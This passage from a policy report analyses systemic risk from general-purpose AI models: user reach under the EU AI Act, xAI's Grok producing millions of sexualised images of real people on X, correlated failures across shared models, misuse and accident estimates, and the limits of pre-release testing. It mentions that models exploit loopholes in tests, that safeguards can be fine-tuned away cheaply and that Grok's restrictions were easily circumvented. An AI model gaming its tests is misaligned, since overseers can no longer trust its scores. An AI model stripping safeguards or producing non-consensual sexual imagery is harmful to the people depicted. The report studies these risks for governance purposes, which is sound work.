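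Wide use can also mean that one fault affects many organisations at once. Suppose that each of 100 hospitals loses its patient-sorting software for one day a year. If the hospitals use unrelated software, none of them has a failure on about three days in four, and when one does, its neighbours can take its patients. If they all rely on one model, they may all lose it on the same day. The hospitals lose a total of 100 days of service a year in both cases, but in the second case the patients have nowhere else to go. To estimate this risk, an assessor needs to know how many users the model has, which organisations rely on it, and what they could use instead.

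### The Joint Research Centre study

The AI Act treats reach as a factor in systemic risk but does not define "reach". In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose a definition and a way to count users. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

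They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model by giving it an input and getting a response. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot and a developer who sends requests through an API, but not someone who reads an article the model wrote.

The study focuses on bias, meaning a model's tendency to select information or frame a discussion in ways that influence its users. A model might usually argue against AI regulation, repeat gender stereotypes in stories, or apply American customs to everyone. It can do this without being especially capable and without its users intending any harm.

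Röttger and colleagues think that risks from reach are probably less severe than risks from frontier capabilities, because reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. But experts disagree about how likely the frontier risks are, whereas risks from reach are "almost certainly materialising right now", since so many people already use these models.

They argue for this claim but do not measure the harm. Many people probably use biased models, and some of them have probably changed their minds as a result. The size of the net effect on society is much less certain, because the effects of different models and users may offset each other. The claim about severity also applies only to reach on its own. If a model can help with a serious crime, more users make it more likely that someone will commit it.

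### How to count users

For chatbots and other user interfaces, the study proposes counting the registered users who send more than N requests to a specific model within a period T, such as a month. If an interface does not require registration, its operator would count internet addresses instead. This is less accurate, since one person may use different addresses at home and at work.

For an API, the provider would count the users who make more than N requests. Röttger and colleagues prefer this to counting API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software, because one customer can create many keys and use each with several models. They also reject counting requests, because one user may make many of them.

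Every organisation whose models have more than a certain number of users would report these figures monthly, whether or not it developed the models. The reports would cover open and closed models, including those that a company runs only for its employees. A public authority would then add up the users of each model. Röttger and colleagues rejected public figures such as downloads, because they do not show how many people use a model, and surveys, because respondents often do not know which model they are using.

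The API count can be far too low, because a single customer may use the API to run an app with a million users. The study's solution is for the app's operator to report those users separately. This causes some double counting, since the operator is also counted as an API user. The authority would also count a person twice if they used the same model through two providers, or through one provider's API and its chatbot.

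Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect. That assumption is safe for app operators, who add only one user each, but less so for people who use several products. If 10 million people each used a model through a chatbot, an email program and a search engine from different companies, the authority would count 30 million users. Exempting small providers would instead make the count too low. If only providers with at least 5,000 users had to report, the count would miss up to eight million people across 2,000 apps with 4,000 users each.

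Röttger and colleagues discuss two thresholds for the number of users. The first determines which providers must report. They expect it to be in the thousands, which would cover hundreds of providers, and the authority could adjust it to capture, say, 90 per cent of all use. The second, perhaps several million users, determines when a model's reach counts as a factor in its systemic risk. They expect a few models to have most of the users, but nobody will know the actual distribution until providers report it, so they suggest starting the reports several months before setting final thresholds. N, the minimum use for someone to count as a user, should be more than one, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users.

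A threshold set in this way would identify the most popular models, but not the number of users at which bias becomes dangerous. The authority would also count the users of each version of a model separately. If a provider divided nine million users equally among three versions with the same bias, each version would count as having only three million.

### People and uses outside the count

Röttger and colleagues exclude indirect exposure because almost every internet user comes across some AI output, so including it would make the count useless. But the exclusion fits poorly with their concern about public opinion. If twenty journalists at a newspaper use a biased model to write for two million readers, the model's reach there counts only the twenty journalists. An assessor could keep the narrow count and add other figures where they exist, such as how many people viewed a model's published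 outputs or received a decision from it.

The study also leaves out individuals who run a model on their own computers for personal use, because there are probably too few of them to affect a total in the millions and making them report would be impractical. Leaving them out is reasonable when estimating gradual influence on opinion, but not when estimating misuse. People who want to avoid monitoring have a particular reason to run their own copy, and a few hundred of them could do more damage than a million ordinary customers.

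The study also excludes use in critical settings such as infrastructure, healthcare and finance. By its measure, a model that controls a water-treatment plant reaches only the plant's few operators. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that such uses may pose systemic risk and propose reach as only one criterion among several. Having few users is not evidence that a model is safe, although having many can be a reason to examine it more closely.

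### One customer with thousands of agents

A company that runs 10,000 agents through one API account counts as one user, although the agents may take millions of actions a day.

Counting one user may still be right for the risks that the study considers, because the agents have no votes and, if only one person reads their output, the model can directly influence only that person. But the count is far too low for shared faults. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can all fail on the same input, such as a hostile prompt or an unusual case. Their agreement can also be misleading. If nine agents approve a tenth agent's mistake because they share its blind spot, their approval is hardly better than one agent's.

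Counting requests would be less useful than counting the agents that run at the same time, the actions that change something outside the system, and the people those actions affect. One agent may make fifty requests to compare hotel prices, while another deletes a database with one. The API provider can't always see what a customer's software does with a model's answers, so the customer would have to supply some of these counts.

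### Grok's sexualised images on X

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which in December 2025 also owned the social network X. X users can mention Grok's account in a public conversation, and everyone can read its reply. That month xAI introduced an image-editing feature, and many people used it to undress women and children in photographs.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, trace the surge in interest to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images from then until 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

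The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classed 12,995 images in a random sample of 20,000 as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share implies about three million sexualised images in total. The group's definition included pictures of people in swimwear, so the total is not a count of illegal or non-consensual images. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated more than 23,000 in total. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

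Two other groups studied different periods. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) covers the weeks before and just after X restricted the feature, and *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) covers public conversations from February and March.

| Who measured | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of images |
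| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% of images |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% of images |
| AI Forensics | 13 to 14 January | People in minimal clothing | Below 10% of images |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Requests for intimate images that Grok fulfilled | About 3% of conversations in which Grok made an image |

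The definitions differ too much for the table to show a precise trend. But sexualised images were already common in late December, before most of the surge. The total number of images then rose fourteenfold, so the number of sexualised ones could have risen as much without any increase in their share.

### What integration added and what the restrictions changed

People could make such images before Grok, but it took more work. Fontana and colleagues describe four steps: finding a suitable tool, obtaining and uploading a photograph of the victim, generating the image in private, and distributing it elsewhere. On X, a user could do all four with a single public reply. The photograph was often already on X, and 95 per cent of the mentions of Grok that AI Forensics collected were replies to other people's posts.

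Before this, Mr. Deepfakes was one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes. Conger and colleagues report that it hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok's account posted far more sexualised images than that in nine days, although the totals are not directly comparable because a video takes more work to make than a picture.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) calls the case "a nearly perfect example" of the risk of building a model into a large platform. The surge supports this. Image editing and the connection to X were both in place before 31 December, so neither can explain the sudden rise. Musk's post publicised the feature, and because Grok was built into X, anyone who saw the results could immediately request their own image. Nobody has published a count of images made privately in Grok's separate app, so there is no way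 to tell how many people would have made such images without X.

Integration also affected which laws applied. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that the British regulator could investigate how the images spread on X but not how the separate Grok service created illegal ones.

On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. It had been free with daily limits, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported that the change shut out the vast majority of users. Of the images AI Forensics studied, verified users requested 22 per cent before the change and virtually all afterwards.

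In mid-January X announced a second restriction, which blocked everyone, including subscribers, from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. TechSpot cited reports that users could easily get around it. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Because the two restrictions came within a week of each other, AI Forensics' figures do not show how much each contributed to the fall.

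Neither restriction covered Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Some of that material was much more explicit than anything Grok posted on X. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported Wired's finding that dozens of sexual deepfakes were still accessible on Grok's website.

The abuse on X did not stop either. Fontana and colleagues collected all their data after both restrictions had begun, and confirmed 1,526 cases among 50,041 conversations. They have no comparable data from before the restrictions, so they cannot say whether abuse fell. They also could not check consent directly, although in all but 57 cases the user referred to the person in the picture as someone other than themselves.

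A few people were responsible for much of this abuse. The cases involved 839 users, about 4 per cent of those who had requested images. The 170 repeat requesters among them accounted for 56 per cent of the cases, and nine of those for 20 per cent. If X had suspended each user after their first case, it would have prevented about 690 cases, or 45 per cent, assuming nobody returned under a new account. Payment could help enforce such bans. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d* discusses it as a way to track offenders, but notes widespread outrage that X was profiting from abuse.

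*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly Grok users in the last quarter of 2025. A user count would have shown that Grok was widely used, but not that it could publish altered photographs of people who had never used it. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok. The European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 and had not concluded it by early December.

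### When many organisations rely on one model

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that this can make society worse off, even if the algorithm is better than any alternative each organisation has, because they all make the same mistakes.

Suppose, for example, that ten employers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same suitable person is one in ten billion. If they all use one model that gives the same answer every time, the chance is 10 per cent. Among 100,000 suitable applicants who apply to all ten, the shared model would leave 10,000 without an offer. The average number of wrong rejections per applicant is one in both cases.

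Using different models may not make their errors independent. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested agents in simulated financial markets. Two highly capable models from different companies had more strongly correlated errors than two weaker models from the same company. When the agents received adversarial information, the market's tracking error (how far it strays from the values it should follow) was five to seven times as large as with random noise alone. These simulations do not show how often real markets would fail this way.

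A standard statistical formula shows why adding more agents does not help. If each of n agents makes an error of typical size σ, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors, the typical error of their average is

typical error of the average = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Suppose 1,000 agents estimate the price of a share, and each is typically wrong by €10. Their average is typically wrong by about 32 cents if their errors are independent, but by about €5.48 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3. Increasing the number of agents to a million would barely reduce the error in the correlated case.

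Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue against assuming that monoculture is bad from a quick analogy with farming, where a single disease can destroy an entire crop. They doubt that it makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere. The hiring example depends heavily on what the model replaces. Human recruiters can share prejudices, so their errors are not independent either. If all ten employers already rejected the same 15 per cent of suitable applicants, a shared model that wrongly rejected 10 per cent would be an improvement. An assessor should therefore compare the model's errors with those of the people or software it would replace, including how often those errors coincide.

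### Whether wide use speeds up repair

More users find faults sooner, and the provider can then correct a hosted model for everyone at once. This only partly offsets the risk of wide use, because a fault found sooner can still have produced just as many bad answers. Suppose a fault gives each user one bad answer a day, and users report one bad answer in 10,000. The first report takes about a day on average with 10,000 users, and about nine seconds with 100 million. In both cases, the model gives about 10,000 bad answers before anyone reports the fault.

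But if the repair then takes three days, the smaller service gives another 30,000 bad answers and the larger one gives 300 million. To give no more bad answers than the smaller one during the repair, the larger service would have to be fixed in about 26 seconds. Early detection therefore helps mainly when the provider can act very quickly, for example by switching off the faulty feature until it is repaired.

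On X, people noticed the problem quickly, but the company took longer to act. AI Forensics' timeline shows that French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, about a week before X introduced the subscription requirement. User reports don't necessarily lead to action. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which, after three weeks, X had removed none of the images that researchers reported as non-consensual nudity, although it promptly removed images they reported for breach of copyright. Outside researchers also need data to find less obvious problems. X refused the team's request for data on Grok in late 2025, and Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* says that it also blocked research by the organisation AlgorithmWatch.

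Some faults stay hidden however many people use a model. Nobody can tell from a single conversation that a model shifts the views of one user in 1,000. Automated checks may also miss a mistake if the model that made it does the checking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when the same kind of model writes, defends and tests software, it is likely to overlook the same weaknesses in all three roles. The paper cites an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs that people had written independently failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

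The environment in which AI systems operate sometimes corrects an error they share before anyone fixes the model. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), AI agents chose freight carriers in a simulated market where prices, capacities and ratings responded to their choices. On the first day, the agents agreed to the extreme degree that earlier research would predict, but whether this agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions rather than on the models. A carrier that everyone chooses can run out of lorries or raise its prices, which gives customers a reason to look elsewhere. No comparable capacity limit or price rise corrects political bias in a chatbot.

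## Which deployment should a risk assessment assume?

Before a model is released, an assessor cannot know how many people will use it, what they will connect it to, or whether its safeguards will hold. Any estimate of risk therefore needs an assumption about deployment. The assessor could assume the deployment the developer plans, one the developer could reasonably foresee, or the worst one possible.

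For example, a company might plan to sell a model to registered software firms as a coding assistant, with filters against its use in cyberattacks. The company could foresee that some customers will connect the assistant to live systems and that a few users will try to write malicious software with it. In the worst case, thieves could steal the weights, remove the safeguards and use the model to attack a power grid.

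### The planned deployment

Safety standards usually start from a product's intended use. The case for stopping there has three premises:

1. The developer knows its plan in detail, so testers can examine the real filters, interface and customers.
2. A safeguard reduces risk only in a deployment that includes it. An assessor who ignores the plan cannot give the developer credit for a filter that works.
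3. A developer should answer for its own decisions, not for everything that other people might do with its product.

Developers know their plans, but they may widen access within months, as Anthropic did with its Mythos-class models. An assessor can deal with this by approving only the stated plan and requiring a new assessment for any wider access, as long as the developer keeps control of the model.

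It is sensible for a risk assessment to take safeguards into account if someone has checked that they work. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, the company would release a model that contributes substantially to a dangerous scenario once it had defined, implemented and validated safeguards.

The premise about responsibility is too narrow. A developer that knows most customers ignore a warning cannot fairly assess its product as if they obeyed the warning. A developer can also easily get a low risk estimate by planning for a narrow deployment, and Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on estimated risk may give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

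### The worst possible deployment

People who want to do harm look for the weakest safeguard, some harms are too large to repair, and a developer may be unable to correct a mistake after release. If all of this is true, it is prudent to assume that capable attackers have the model and have removed its protections.

The argument is convincing for open weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They recommend judging a hosted model as its provider runs it, but an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning. They point out that ordinary users do not need the skill to remove safeguards, because a professional team can do it once and publish the altered copy.

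A hosted service is different because its provider can repair a filter or close an account. A worst-case assessment would give the same result whether the provider had excellent filters or none, so it would not reward the provider for building good ones. The worst case also has no natural limit. Somebody could connect almost any model that writes code to a badly designed chemical plant, and an assessor who assumed this would have to reject every capable model, including many that people have used for years without a disaster.

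An assessor can avoid much of this difficulty by assuming the worst case for some factors and not others. It is realistic to assume that someone will remove an open-weight model's refusals, but not that every user wants to commit a crime. Companies already lean towards the worst case when they test capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists, among the features of their policies, the intention to test models in a way that does not underestimate their capabilities.

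### The reasonably foreseeable deployment

A developer bears some responsibility for a harm that it could have foreseen and prevented with reasonable effort, even if other people cause it. Developers can foresee many harms from records of how people used earlier products. People had used deepfake apps to undress others in photographs for years before xAI added image editing to Grok. xAI could therefore have foreseen the same misuse of Grok, whatever uses it had planned, and it was better placed to prevent that misuse than the people in the photographs.

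The dispute is over what counts as foreseeable. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) agree that decision-makers have to look beyond intended uses, but find that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. An advanced model's abilities depend on its prompts, tools and connections to other systems, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse it.

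It is fairer to hold developers to what a competent developer would have found by looking than to what they themselves foresaw. Otherwise, a company that never looked for misuse would have the fewest duties. After an accident, people tend to think it was obvious all along, so a dated list of scenarios, written before release, would help settle later arguments about what was foreseeable. The list should at least include anything people have done with a comparable product and anything the developer's own testers managed to do.

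Misuse is hardest to foresee for new abilities, because they have no history of it. For such cases, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends margins of safety that allow for errors in estimating risk and in judging safeguards. For example, if attackers get past a filter in 5 per cent of tests, an assessor might assume that they will get past it in 20 per cent of attempts after deployment. The developer still has a reason to improve the filter, because a better test result would lower the assumed rate.

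For a hosted model, the best general assumption is the foreseeable deployment with such a margin, because the provider can correct some of its mistakes. For open weights, the assessor should assume that users have removed every safeguard they can, but still estimate realistically how many of them want to do harm. Assessors can also use different assumptions for different questions. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies on safety, describes how Anthropic separately considers what a model could contribute to a catastrophe, how an adversary could misuse the deployed system, and how well Anthropic's security protects the model.

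### An illustrative estimate of misuse

A simple formula shows how much the assumption matters:

successful attacks a year = people with access × share who attempt harm × share who get past safeguards × added chance of success.

The added chance is how much the model raises an attacker's chance of success. All the numbers below are invented. One person in a million attempts a particular serious crime each year, and the model raises that person's chance of success by 2 percentage points.

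| Deployment | People with access | Expected attempters | Share past safeguards | Added successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hosted service | 10 million | 10 | 5% | 0.01 |
| Open weights | 10 million | 10 | 100% | 0.2 |
| Vetted users, safeguards off | 5,000 | 0.005 | 100% | 0.0001 |

The model has the same capability in every row, but the public service would lead to an average of one additional successful crime every hundred years, the open weights to one every five years, and the vetted programme to one every ten thousand years.

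The highest estimate is 2,000 times the lowest. Koessler and colleagues cite British nuclear rules under which a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million, which is only a hundredfold difference. Those limits concern a different kind of risk, but if a regulator set limits for AI misuse with a similar gap, the assumed deployment alone could move a model from acceptable to unacceptable.

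The formula gives the number of crimes, so an assessor would still have to multiply the result by the harm each crime does to estimate the total damage. It also assumes that each attacker makes one attempt per year.

### Where the estimate breaks down

A programme that offers a model without safeguards is especially attractive to attackers. If one determined criminal gets into the vetted group with a false identity or a stolen account, the expected number of attempters rises from 0.005 to 1, and the estimate rises to 0.02 successes a year, twice that of the public service. Good vetting might instead reduce the expected number of attempters below 0.005, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how well the vetting works.

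The factors also affect one another. People who can get past a filter are probably more skilled than those who cannot. Suppose the 5 per cent who get past it gain 10 percentage points from the model, while the others would gain about 1.6. The average is still about 2, so the estimate for open weights does not change, but the estimate for the public service rises from 0.01 to 0.05. Highly skilled attackers may also have needed no help, which would lower the estimate for the public service instead.

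*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which is based partly on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most current risk models treat their factors as independent and that this is rarely justified. The four factors in the formula form six pairs, any of which could be correlated, and ten factors would form 45 pairs. Adding detail to a risk model can therefore add unsupported assumptions faster than it adds information.

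Attackers' attempts may also succeed or fail together. A figure of 5 per cent could mean that each attacker independently has a one in twenty chance of getting past the filter, or that in one year out of twenty somebody publishes a technique that works for everyone. The average number of successes is the same, but in the second case the service is as dangerous as open weights for the whole year unless the provider repairs the filter.

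The formula also leaves out theft. If thieves have a 1 per cent chance each year of stealing the vetted model and publishing it, and publication leads to 0.2 successes a year, theft adds 0.002 to the first year's estimate, twenty times the risk from the vetted users. In this example, the developer would do better to spend money on securing the weights than on stricter vetting.

The added chance of success, a measure of marginal risk, is smaller when attackers already have substitutes for the new model. If a free model already provides 1.9 of the 2 percentage points, publishing the new one leads to 0.01 successes a year instead of 0.2. The added chance may also become harder to measure. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks carried out without AI to become scarce as attackers use AI in more of their work, so researchers may have to recruit volunteers and compare their performance with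 and without a model.

The estimate is still useful if the assessor varies the inputs and reports the resulting range. It shows that the number of attackers in the vetted group and the chance of theft deserve more investigation than, say, whether the public service has 10 or 12 million users.

### Why accidents need a different formula

The misuse formula gives zero if nobody attempts harm, so it leaves out the accidents that honest users have. Refusal training does little to prevent these accidents, because the user has asked for something legitimate. Accident risk also depends more on the number of actions than on the number of people.

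Suppose the 5,000 vetted users are engineers who run agents on electricity networks. Each engineer's agents take 200 actions a day, and one action in ten million causes a power cut. Together, the agents take a million actions a day and cause a power cut every ten days on average. So the deployment with the lowest risk of misuse could have a serious accident problem.

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes a calculation that suits accidents better. For each request, it adds the cost of computing, retries and human review to the probability of each kind of failure multiplied by the loss that failure causes. An operator would choose the system that delivers the most value after these costs.

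For example, a shop's AI assistant might wrongly issue a refund in one request out of 500, at an average loss of €40. The expected loss is 8 cents per request. A check that prevents nine out of ten of these errors would save 7.2 cents per request, so it is worth having if it costs 5 cents. The same check would be a waste of money for an assistant that only tidies meeting notes.

Abbas and colleagues set a maximum probability for each severe harm, such as a dangerous clinical error, rather than assigning it a monetary value. They rule out any system that exceeds one of these limits, however much money it saves. Their method does not determine the limits, so someone still has to choose them. An operator may also struggle to show that a system meets a very low limit, because rare failures seldom appear in tests.

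### Published methods for combining the factors

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI developed a framework that analyses risk in terms of deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. The environment includes the field of use, the users, the infrastructure and the available oversight. A threat source is anything that could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a human error or a model with goals its developers did not intend. Enabling capabilities are the abilities that make the harm possible. In the misuse formula, access and safeguards belong mainly to the environment, the attempters are the threat source, and the added chance depends largely on capability.

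Under the framework, assessors use these factors to build scenarios, rather than multiplying them, and then place a model in a green, yellow or red zone. Green allows routine deployment with monitoring, yellow calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red means suspending development or deployment. An assessor therefore has to assume a deployment to find the zone, even though the zone determines which deployment is acceptable. The sensible approach is to assess a proposed deployment, tighten it if the risk is too high, and assess it again.

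Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the method to 18 models available by July 2025. None reached the red zone, and most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. Those models are now old, and the results rest mostly on tests of the models, with less evidence about deployment. The laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most models' biological and chemical risks, and said a firmer conclusion would need detailed work on the threats. It gave no zone for collusion between agents because a model's capability alone was not enough to assess that risk.

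Tse and colleagues adapt the framework to open weights and add societal resilience, which is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A release becomes unacceptable when the other three factors together exceed what society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country where companies that make DNA to order screen every sequence for dangerous material, but not in one where they do not. This is reasonable in theory but hard to apply to open weights, because people in both countries can download them, so the developer would have to plan for the less resilient country.

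Other researchers have tried to put numbers on the factors. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each calculates

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

Some risk assessments divide an attack into steps and estimate the probability of each step, assuming the previous one succeeded. Because every step has to succeed, small improvements at each step compound. If AI raised an attacker's chance of success at each of five steps from 50 to 60 per cent, the chance of completing the attack would rise from about 3 to 8 per cent.

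Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI available in late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. They assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to it, which is close to the worst case for safeguards. To apply the result to a hosted service, an assessor would have to estimate how many attackers get past its protections. The risk models also leave out how defenders might respond with AI of their own.

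The numbers are also uncertain because language models playing the part of experts made the estimates for all nine scenarios, while human experts, nine of them, made estimates for only one, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. In that scenario, the two groups' probabilities were within 6 per cent of each other on average, but the language models' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. If two such quantities are each 70 per cent too low, their product is 91 per cent too low. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the models'. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions, though publishing them lets other experts see where they disagree.

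Jackson and colleagues compare this approach with one that uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which each factor's probability depends on the factors that lead to it. The network estimates whether a threat will cross a limit that calls for action, such as a pause in deployment, and it can include defences. This method does not assume the factors are independent, but it needs much more information. A factor with ten causes, each present or absent, needs 1,024 probabilities. A standard network also cannot represent feedback, such as attackers changing their methods in response to a new defence.

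For most release decisions today, the scenarios are more useful than the estimates of total expected damage. A company can learn from a scenario that an attack depends on one difficult step, and then test whether its model helps with that step, without knowing whether the expected damage is $10 million or $100 million.

### How far tests predict behaviour in use

Tests before release show only what testers manage to draw out of a model, so they are better evidence that it can do something than that it cannot. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary tests, in which testers give a model inputs and examine the outputs, show only that its worst behaviour is at least as bad as what testers observe. Testers get closer to finding the worst behaviour by fine-tuning the model as an attacker would. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests, so a high score does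 not always show that a model has the ability the test was meant to measure.

Even a perfectly realistic test can miss rare failures. If testers try 3,000 representative requests and see none fail, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A service that handles 10 million requests a day could still have almost 10,000 failures a day. The testers would need 30 million requests without a failure to be equally confident that the service would have fewer than one failure a day. They can reduce this number by concentrating on the situations where failure is most likely, but only if they know what those are.

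A deployed system may also differ from the one that testers saw. Abbas and colleagues note that a system short of computing capacity may consider less text, search fewer documents or switch off the component that checks its answers. Tests run when demand is low would not reveal this. OpenAI likewise discovered some failures of its model for long tasks only when employees began using it.

Jackson and colleagues found broad agreement that testers should design tests around particular risk scenarios. They welcome more open-ended exercises, such as the British AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The EU's Code of Practice also expects developers to match their tests to expected use. These tests are a better guide to risk than exam questions, but they do not measure how many attackers exist or how quickly a hospital's staff would notice an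 intrusion.

Developers sometimes have to decide whether to release a model while the evidence about its risks is inconclusive. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies released the models with additional safeguards. This was reasonable for hosted services, but the same uncertainty is a stronger reason to delay release when the weights would be open.

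### When to reopen an assessment

An assessment should record the deployment it assumes, so that people can tell when it no longer applies. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change in a model's training data, later training, architecture, tools, abilities as an agent or form of release. Changes that look like ordinary product improvements can matter too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the example of a model updated to accept longer inputs, which lets it learn more from the material a user supplies. An attacker could give it an entire technical manual that was too long for the earlier version.

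Changes outside the model can also make an assessment out of date:

| Change | What it affects | What to assess again |
|---|---|---|
| More training or longer inputs | The model may have new abilities | Capabilities, with safeguards off |
| A new tool or wider permissions | Mistakes and attacks can do more damage | The worst action the system can now take |
| An update to a hosted model | Deployers tested the previous version | Each deployer's most important tasks |
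| Wider access or publication of the weights | More attackers can use the model, perhaps without safeguards | The misuse estimate |
| A published jailbreak or a theft | Many attackers may get past safeguards at once | Filters, access and security |
| Use by hospitals or other essential services | An error or outage can do more harm | The accident estimate and emergency alternatives |
| Better defences or a free rival model | The added chance of success may fall | Whether restrictions are still worthwhile |

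A provider may update its model without the deployer knowing, and Abbas and colleagues warn that such updates can change behaviour the deployer had already checked. A hospital could protect itself by running a fixed set of difficult cases through the model every week. If the answers change, it can stop using the model for such cases until someone finds out why.

Some changes are gradual, so a regular review is necessary as well. A service that grows by 5 per cent a month will have about 80 per cent more users after a year, although no single month's growth would seem to justify a new assessment. Progress in AI also makes general surveys out of date within months. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated Shanghai AI Laboratory's analysis in February 2026, about seven months after the original.

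A staged release lets a developer reassess before each step. Tse and colleagues describe how vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3, a Z.AI model, in controlled settings before wider access began. Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Each stage can provide evidence for the next, but good behaviour on a hosted service is weak evidence of what people will do once they can remove the safeguards.

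A new assessment can still be useful after a model's weights are public, even though the developer cannot recall them. If Z.AI discovered a dangerous ability in a published model, it could warn users, ask hosting sites to remove copies and help defenders repair the systems most at risk. It would also have a reason to withhold the next model.

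## How EU law counts deployment factors

In the European Union, providers cannot choose all of these assumptions themselves. The AI Act determines which models need a systemic risk assessment, and a code of practice sets out what the assessment should cover. Both take deployment into account, but it affects what providers have to do more than which models the rules cover.

### Two tracks

The AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their use, but it has separate rules for general-purpose models, which place duties only on providers. The European Commission's questions and answers on the Act give a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the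 models from theft. Publishing a model as open source does not exempt its provider from these duties.

An AI agent usually falls under both tracks, because it is a system that contains a general-purpose model. A model that only its developer uses can also fall under the Act. The Commission treats such a model as on the market if the internal use is essential to a service for others in the EU, or affects the rights of people there.

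The Commission also treats all versions that one provider develops from the same large training run as a single model. Under that rule, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one model with two kinds of access. If the Commission counted users the same way, a provider could not make a model's reach look smaller by splitting its users among several versions.

The rule for outsiders who modify a model is less satisfactory. They become its provider only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the usual sign of this is using more than a third as much computation as the original training. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals can take a tiny fraction of that, so a person can make a model much more dangerous without coming near the threshold.

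### When a model has systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society.
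- It can spread widely along the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on the model.

Reach is therefore one way to satisfy the market condition. On a plain reading, it does not replace the condition about capabilities.

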